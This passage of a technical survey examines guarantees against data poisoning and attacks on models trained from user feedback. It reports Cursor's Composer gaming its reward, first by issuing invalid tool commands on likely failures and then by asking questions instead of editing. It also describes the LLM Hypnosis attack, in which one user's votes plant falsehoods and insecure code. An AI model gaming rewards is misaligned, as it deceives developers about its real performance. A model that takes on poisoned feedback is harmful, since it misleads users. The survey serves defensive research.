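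Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, apply this idea to image classifiers with up to 11 million parameters. They call a model unsafe if poisoning lowers its test accuracy by more than a set amount. Nobody can write a suitable B for such a model by hand, so they train a second neural network to act as B. This network takes all the classifier's parameters as input and learns from data generated by 1,500 to 5,000 simulated poisoned runs. The certified radius is the largest change to each poisoned image for which B passes all the checks.

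The table gives the main results. "Any pixel" means a limit on how much each pixel can change, and "whole image" means a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The last column gives the largest change at which the model kept the stated accuracy under the simulated attacks.

| Dataset and model | Simulated attack | Limit on | Accuracy | Certified radius | Radius in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
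| MNIST digits, convolutional | Gradient-based, all images | Any pixel | 90% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | | | 80% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| SVHN house numbers, ResNet | Gradient-based, 90% of images | Whole image | 75% | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| | | | 60% | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| SVHN, fully connected | Backdoor, 10% of images | Any pixel | 80% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| | | | 60% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet | Bullseye Polytope, 20% of images | Whole image | 70% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
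| | | | 60% | 0.68 | 0.84 |

These radii are far larger than anything interval methods have certified for networks of this size, but they come with a different kind of guarantee. B has learned from a finite number of runs and may fail elsewhere. To check it, Taheri and colleagues generate N new runs and solve a scenario program, which finds the worst margin by which these runs meet the three conditions. If the true probability of a violation were above v, the chance that N independent runs would all pass would be below (1 − v)^N. Setting this chance to β gives

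N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − v)

With N = 1,800 and β = 0.0001, v is about 0.5%. The bounds on v for the results in the table range from 0.5% to 1.5%, each with 99.99% confidence.

### Does the guarantee cover the rare run?

An attacker doesn't draw poisoned data at random, so a small probability of violation offers little protection if the attacker can find the violations. Suppose a tester checks the mean estimator with η = 0.1 by adding 1 or −1 to each of 50 points, with random signs. The estimate can move by more than 0.95 only if the last 15 alterations all have the same sign, which happens in at most one run in 16,000. After 1,800 runs, the tester would most likely have found no violation and would correctly conclude that violations have a probability below 0.5%. But an attacker who adds 1 every time moves the estimate by 0.995.

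Taheri and colleagues use much stronger attacks than random signs, but the same reasoning applies. Their proof covers all but a small share of the poisoning scenarios drawn from the sampling distribution. A better attack, like those of Koh and colleagues against data filters, falls outside that distribution. The result is therefore a statistical test against known attacks, not a strict certificate.

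The search for the certified radius starts at the radius from the simulations and reduces it until B passes, so both radii in the table depend on the same attacks. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that the certified radius is near the true one. The true radius against the best attacker could be smaller than either.

It is also unclear what the barrier adds to the sampling. If none of the 1,800 new runs loses too much accuracy, the same formula gives the same bound, without any barrier, on the probability that another run would. A barrier could add more if it held at every step, but the printed algorithm stores only the first and last parameters of each run. So it never checks the third condition at the steps in between, where the induction relies on it.

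These gaps matter most against adaptive attackers. In the simulations, the attacker poisons the dataset before training starts and never reacts to the model. The definition of a barrier covers attackers who react, but the sampled version provides no evidence about them.

Taheri and colleagues also report larger radii than RAB, a certificate based on randomised smoothing. On MNIST under a backdoor attack, for example, they certify a radius of 0.15 at 80% accuracy, compared with 0.10 for RAB. The comparison favours their method because its guarantee covers only the kind of attack they simulated, while RAB's covers every backdoor pattern within its radius.

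### Votes over separate models

A developer can certify training without analyzing its dynamics by limiting how many models each poisoned example can affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of many partitions, train a separate model on each partition and take a majority vote. Inserting or deleting one example affects one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 620 of 1,000 models vote for the first class and 300 for the second. Each insertion can move at most one vote from the first class to the second, which reduces the lead of 320 by 2, so the prediction stays the same after any 159 insertions. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, since the altered version may be assigned to another partition.

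The proof works for any type of model and any inserted example. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, they certified half against only nine, because each model sees a small part of the data and the task is harder to learn from few examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on models trained on clean data. A related method, bagging, trains the models on random subsets and gives probabilistic bounds.

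The voting argument also holds against an adaptive attacker under three conditions. First, the assignment rule must depend only on the example, because if it used the order of arrival, one insertion could move all later examples to different partitions. Second, the models must train independently. Third, the clean data must not depend on the models' earlier predictions. A model whose partition contains no poison then casts the same vote as it would have without the attack, whatever the attacker has seen.

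The budget, however, covers the entire run. If attackers supply 5% of a stream, they have sent 160 examples by the time 3,200 have arrived, and the guarantee in the example above no longer holds. The interval method's budget applies to each batch separately, but its intervals widen as training continues. Neither method gives a useful guarantee for a neural network that learns from a poisoned stream indefinitely.

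### Random noise and privacy

Randomised smoothing trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data and predicts the class that most of them choose. Suppose the developer flips each binary label with probability 0.4. If an attacker flips one label before this noise is added, the probability of any particular noisy dataset rises by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After n flips, the factor is at most 1.5^n. If 99% of the models trained on noisy copies of the clean data choose the right class, nine flips can raise the share of wrong votes from 1% to at most 38%, so the majority stays right. With ten flips the bound rises to 58%, which no longer guarantees a correct majority.

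Different kinds of noise protect against different changes, such as altered pixels or backdoor patterns. The noise also makes learning harder. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compared their intervals with a smoothing method that applied only to linear models and flipped labels. The intervals could certify more predictions than smoothing when the number of flips was small.

Differential privacy gives a similar inequality for the training algorithm as a whole. A private learner adds enough noise that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance for failure. Suppose the factor is 1.65, the allowance is zero, and clean training produces a harmful model 1% of the time. With four altered examples, the probability of a harmful model is at most 7.4%. With ten, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Taheri and colleagues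 note that such certificates tend to be conservative and may require enough noise to reduce accuracy on clean data.

Bose and colleagues class both smoothing and privacy certificates as guarantees against attackers who don't adapt. This fits the standard versions, which compare datasets fixed before training. Whether the certificates extend to adaptive attackers depends on when the learner draws its noise. If the learner adds fresh noise to each label after the attacker has chosen that label, the factor of 1.5 applies at every attacked step, whatever the attacker has seen. The factors multiply as before, and the bound for a single noisy model still holds.

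The majority vote is less secure because an attacker who watches all the models can choose labels that mislead many of them at once. Their errors are then no longer independent, so the bound on the average share of wrong votes doesn't guarantee that the majority is right. If the learner draws its noise before training and the attacker can work out that noise, even the bound for a single model fails.

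The same reasoning applies to private learners that add fresh noise at every update. Their guarantee extends to adaptive attackers if each update satisfies the privacy inequality for every possible earlier model. Some privacy proofs obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming that outsiders never see the intermediate models or don't know which examples are in each batch. An attacker who watches the learner between updates may know both, so the developer can't rely on the extra protection.

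## What do these guarantees say about models trained on user feedback?

Products that learn from their users train a large neural network on feedback that almost anyone can send. The bounds and certificates so far don't cover such a system as a whole, but some theorems cover simplified versions in which people compare two answers and an attacker reverses some of their choices.

### Two training loops in use

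In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor retrains Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights and releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. In a trial on live users, the method made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

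*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower loop that Meta used to produce 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compare pairs of answers, reward models learn to predict their choices, and the chat model is trained to give answers that the reward models score highly.

| Part of the loop | Composer | CharacterFlywheel |
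|---|---|---|
| State | All of the model's weights | Weights of the chat model and the reward models |
| Input | Rewards computed from users' reactions | Annotators' comparisons, users' conversations and, in a minor role, users' reactions |
| Delay | About five hours | Roughly a month between releases |
| Filter | Tests before release | Safety and privacy checks, removal of near-duplicates, limits on the mix of data, a week-long trial on part of the traffic |

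The delay between releases limits how well an attacker can adapt. The model doesn't change until the next release, so an attacker can't see the effect of its latest feedback before then. Against Composer, an attacker can adjust its plan about five times a day.

Delay also makes the learner less stable. Suppose the scalar mean estimator has η = 0.5, starts at 0 and receives the value 1 every time. It moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and never passes 1. If each step instead uses the previous version's error, the estimate moves to 0.5, 1 and 1.25 before it turns back, because the learner keeps correcting an error it has already removed. This delay lowers the value of η at which the estimate stops settling from 2 to 1.

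Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for training each version on data from that version, because older data make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues found that prompts from the latest version's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than prompts from earlier versions.

### When the model influences its own data

In most of the earlier examples, the clean data did not depend on the learner, but users react to what the model does, so training can teach it to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 20%, a real attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a discarded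 example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward again. So a filter that drops data, or a reward that ignores some outcomes, can change what the model learns to do even without an attacker.

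Cursor uses the same effect on purpose in Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of Tab's reward from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

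on average, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%.

An attacker can do more damage by concentrating its feedback. Suppose attackers supply 5% of the reactions to every kind of suggestion and accept everything. If honest users accept a suggestion with probability p, the observed acceptance rate is 0.95p + 0.05, and the model starts to show suggestions that honest users accept only 21% of the time. If the attackers instead supply half of the reactions to one rare kind of suggestion, its observed acceptance rate is at least 50%, so the model shows it even if every honest user rejects it.

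### Why Meta doesn't train directly on reactions

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up, or whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
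- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer.
- The predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

These errors don't cancel as more people respond, because many users share them. They keep pushing the model in one direction, and a smaller learning rate doesn't remove that bias.

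The twelfth version of Meta's model was optimized too strongly for a learned reward. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts, compared with a win rate of 50–65% for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher on only 43.7%. In the live trial, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now tries to keep the win rate below 65%, and it uses predicted reactions only as an extra score when it selects answers for the training data.

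### An attack by an ordinary user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant false information in a language model. Like any user, the attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers. The model writes every answer itself, so the attacker can reinforce only what it already produces in response to some prompt.

In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them from the attacker. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the attack's form. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In a similar attack on code, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks contained an insecure setting. Scores on a general knowledge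 test hardly changed.

The effects were weaker than they look from some of these numbers. Guessing between two statements would pick the false one 50% of the time, so a model that picked it 51% of the time no longer preferred the truth but did not reliably choose the falsehood. On open-ended questions about the animal or the news, the attack had no effect even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. The falsehood appeared in 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned.

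The training method mattered too. The main experiments used a method that learns from single votes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers, the rates were only 11% on the two-choice test and 5% on open-ended questions. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but judging by these rates, the attack was much weaker with DPO.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. For false news, 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when 10,000 clean examples diluted the poisoned ones a hundredfold. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean examples don't cancel the attack because they push the parameters in mostly unrelated directions. An attacker who supplies 1% of all feedback may still supply all the feedback on one subject.

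A bound on average regret offers little protection against such an attack. If one question in 100,000 concerns the poisoned subject and the model gets every such question wrong, with a loss of 1 each time, the average loss rises by only 0.00001.

### How reversed labels change a preference model

Theories of learning from comparisons usually assume that each answer a to a prompt x has a reward

r(x, a) = θᵀφ(x, a)

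where φ(x, a) is a list of d known features and θ is a list of unknown weights. A person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Meta's reward models also use. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half of the time, and if they differ by 1, the better answer wins 73.1% of the time.

The attacker corrupts the feedback by reversing labels. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 comparisons of the same two answers, and the better one wins 731 of them. The learner infers a reward difference of ln(731/269), which is about 1. If the attacker reverses 100 of the 731 labels, the inferred difference falls to 0.54, and 231 reversals reduce it to zero.

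*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a general version of this count for DPO with fixed features. Let y be 1 if the label favours a and −1 if it favours b, let δ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let β be a constant in the DPO loss. The gradient for one comparison is −yβδ times the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. Reversing the label changes the gradient to yβδ times the probability of the original label. The two probabilities sum to 1, so each reversal shifts the gradient by exactly yβδ, whatever the current parameters are.

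For training to end at a target model, these shifts have to cancel the gradient g of the clean loss at that model. If each answer's features have length at most 1, then δ has length at most 2, and the attacker needs at least

‖g‖/(2β)

reversals. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, let β = 1 and δ = 1, and ignore regularisation. At the model with no preference, each of the 731 labels contributes −0.5 to the gradient and each of the 269 contributes 0.5, for a total of −231. The formula guarantees that the attacker needs at least 116 reversals, and using the actual value of δ raises this to 231. The formula is a certificate against attackers with smaller budgets, but it doesn't carry over to a full neural network, where each shift generally depends on the current parameters.

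### Regret with reversed comparisons

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that receives a prompt in each round, chooses two answers and receives a label for which one a person prefers. An attacker sees both answers and the true preference, and may reverse up to C labels over T rounds. To get the regret for a round, subtract each answer's reward from the best answer's reward and add the two differences.

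The learner gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, using the same kind of rule as the linear bandit learner of He and colleagues. Each comparison gets weight min(1, h/s), where s is the learner's uncertainty and h is a threshold. Suppose h = 0.05 and s = 1/√N, where N is the total weight of the comparisons on a subject so far, starting at 1. The first comparison on a new subject then has a weight of 0.05, and the first hundred have a total weight of about 11. Comparisons on that subject get full weight only after about 760 of them.

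This rule weakens a burst of false votes on an obscure subject, but it discounts honest votes there in the same way. If only the attacker votes on the subject, the false votes still determine the estimate. The regret bound allows for this through a term that grows with C:

d√T/κ + dC/κ

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of σ over all possible reward differences. When κ is small, some answers are so much better than others that people almost always agree, and their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. Di and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so other algorithms can't do much better in general.

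If the features and θ have length at most 1, reward differences lie between −2 and 2, so κ is 0.105 and the regret is at most 4 per round. Total regret over a million rounds therefore can't exceed 4,000,000, and any bound above that is uninformative. With 10 features, the bound is about 95,000 with no reversals and each reversal adds about 95, so it is informative up to about 41,000 reversals, or 4.1% of the labels. With 100 features, the limit is about 3,200 reversals, or 0.32%. With 1,000 features, the bound is uninformative even if every label is honest, because it is about 9,500,000 before any reversals are added.

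Larger reward differences weaken the bound further. If they can reach 4, κ falls to 0.018 and the bound becomes about six times as large. For the function σ used here, Di and colleagues also give an algorithm that removes κ from the clean term, but not from the term with C.

### Several imperfect sources

A developer can ask several annotators or automated judges about the same pair of outputs. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner with this kind of feedback in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each episode, such as a conversation, the learner gets one label from each of M sources, comparing its output with a fixed reference model's. The goal is to maximise the probability that an ideal judge prefers the learner's output, so the regret over K episodes is at most K.

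Each source may prefer the learner's output with a somewhat different probability than the ideal judge. For every source, these differences may add up to at most ω over the run. Apart from logarithms, factors for the number of features and the cost of learning how the environment responds, the regret is at most of order

√(K/M) + ω

and Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. With K = 1,000,000 and ω = 100, this gives 1,100 for one source, 200 for 100 sources and 110 for 10,000. More sources average out random noise but not an error that they share. A learner that ignores the error and treats the labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, which is 100,000 here.

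The bound is more useful when many annotators make small errors than when a few are attackers, because ω has to cover the worst annotator's total error. Suppose the ideal judge prefers the learner's output 60% of the time, and one annotator always reverses the label. That annotator is off by 0.2 in every episode, so over a million episodes both ω and the bound are at least 200,000. Yet if only one annotator in 100 does this, the average label shifts by just 0.002.

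### The worst outcomes

A developer may care more about the worst conversations than about the average one. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by the average reward of its worst outcomes, those in the lowest share α. With α = 0.1, for example, only the worst 10% count. In each of K episodes, a person compares the outcome with a fixed reference, and an attacker may reverse up to C labels. If the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, its regret is at most of order

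(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

up to logarithmic factors, where d is again the number of reward features and κ the smallest slope of σ. The attacker gains from a small α because an error confined to the worst 10% of outcomes counts ten times as much in their average as in the overall average.

The table applies this formula to a million episodes. It assumes that no outcome's reward differs from the reference's by more than 1, so κ is 0.197 and the regret can't exceed 2,000,000.

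| Features d | Share of outcomes that count, α | Bound without reversals | Reversals at which the bound reaches 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51,000 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 161,000 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 1% | 509,000 | 290 |
| 100 | 100% | 509,000 | 2,900 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,610,000 | 77 |
| 100 | 1% | 5,090,000 | Already above it |

The bound is much weaker than in the table once it includes the constants and logarithms, which Ni and Lai state in full. With a 1% chance of failure for each of the three events in the proof, 10 features, α = 100% and no reversals, it becomes informative only after about 3 million comparisons. With 1,000 reversals instead, it takes about 25 million.

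The algorithm did better in simulations than this suggests. In a small problem with two features, 6,000 episodes, 20 reversals and α = 20%, giving less weight to uncertain comparisons cut the regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650. A version that did not account for attacks sometimes had lower regret than the robust one. However, in every run with 80 reversals, the true reward fell outside that version's estimated range.

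### Assumptions that fail in real products

In the tables and examples, the regret bounds for comparisons assume that rewards are linear in fixed features. So does the certificate that Bose and colleagues computed for reward models trained on HelpSteer. Cursor updates all of Composer's weights, so the features change with every release. Even if the features stayed fixed, a model with thousands of them would need far more comparisons before these bounds became informative.

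The algorithms also need an upper limit on C or ω, but a developer can't count the false reactions. If false reactions are a constant share of all feedback, C grows as the product collects more feedback. In the setting of Di and colleagues, reversing 1% of the labels adds 0.95 per round to the regret bound with 10 features and 9.5 with 100, while the largest possible regret per round is 4.

In the theory, the learner can revise its estimate after every comparison and then choose what to show next, but Composer keeps the same weights for about five hours at a time. Cursor's reported signals, such as whether an edit stays in the code, also don't compare two answers to the same request. Turning them into comparisons would require an assumption about what the user would have done with another answer.

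Finally, C is finite only if something limits how much feedback an attacker can send. With a limit of 10 votes per account, an attacker with 10 accounts can cast 100 votes. If accounts are free and the developer can't link those that belong to one person, the per-account limit doesn't bound C.

### Can batches, caps and release tests fill the gap?

Products may have protections that the theorems leave out. A large batch gives each reaction little weight, a cap per user limits the attacker's input, and a release test rejects bad models. Each protection has a counterpart in control theory but needs careful design.

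Interval certificates require a limit on the number of altered examples per batch, which a cap on each user's reactions could provide. If an attacker has 20 accounts and each may contribute 10 reactions to a batch, at most 200 are false. But each user's total across batches also has to be capped. If a new version is trained every five hours, an account limited to 10 reactions per batch can still send 100 in about two days, as many as Hillel and colleagues needed for a measurable effect. Since their attack depended on the number of votes on one subject, a cap per subject would help more than a limit on the attacker's share of the whole batch.

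A release test guarantees that no released model fails it, whatever data the attacker sent, but it doesn't cover behaviour outside the test. The poisoned models in the MIT study, for example, would have passed its general knowledge test. If the release test compares each version with the one before and allows a drop of up to 0.1 points, 48 releases in ten days can lower the score by 4.8 points. A fixed minimum score prevents this drift, just as a fixed filter limited the mean estimator while Kloft and Laskov's moving filter did not.

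*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much a filter on feedback can matter. In its experiments, a small language model worked in a simulated online shop by day and trained each night on the attempts that a filter had accepted. When the filter used the true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 and stayed there. A filter based on users' reactions sometimes accepted failed attempts because users had politely said thanks. With this filter, three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when each had trained on one to three of these failures.

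A stricter filter cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that it classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. With this filter, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after a single mistake. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22 even though their lessons remained clean, apparently because the filter accepted too few lessons. Across 97 two-week runs, final scores were usually lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (rank correlation −0.81).

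These results also suggest that larger batches help. In the three runs that collapsed under the first filter, failures made up at least 96% of what the model learned, so there was almost no good data to dilute them. But no filter on reactions can recover information the user lacks. In a customer-service task where users couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures the user had thanked the model for.

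The evidence from products is encouraging but indirect, because the problems Cursor and Meta found came from training on imperfect rewards, not from hostile users. Cursor's monitoring caught Composer's excessive questions. Meta's live trial exposed the problem with its twelfth version, and the next three versions improved engagement again. Neither company describes a cap on feedback per user, although Meta limits conversations with any one character to 3% of the training sample. A more direct test would repeat the attack of Hillel and colleagues over many releases with all three protections in place and measure how many accounts the attacker needs.
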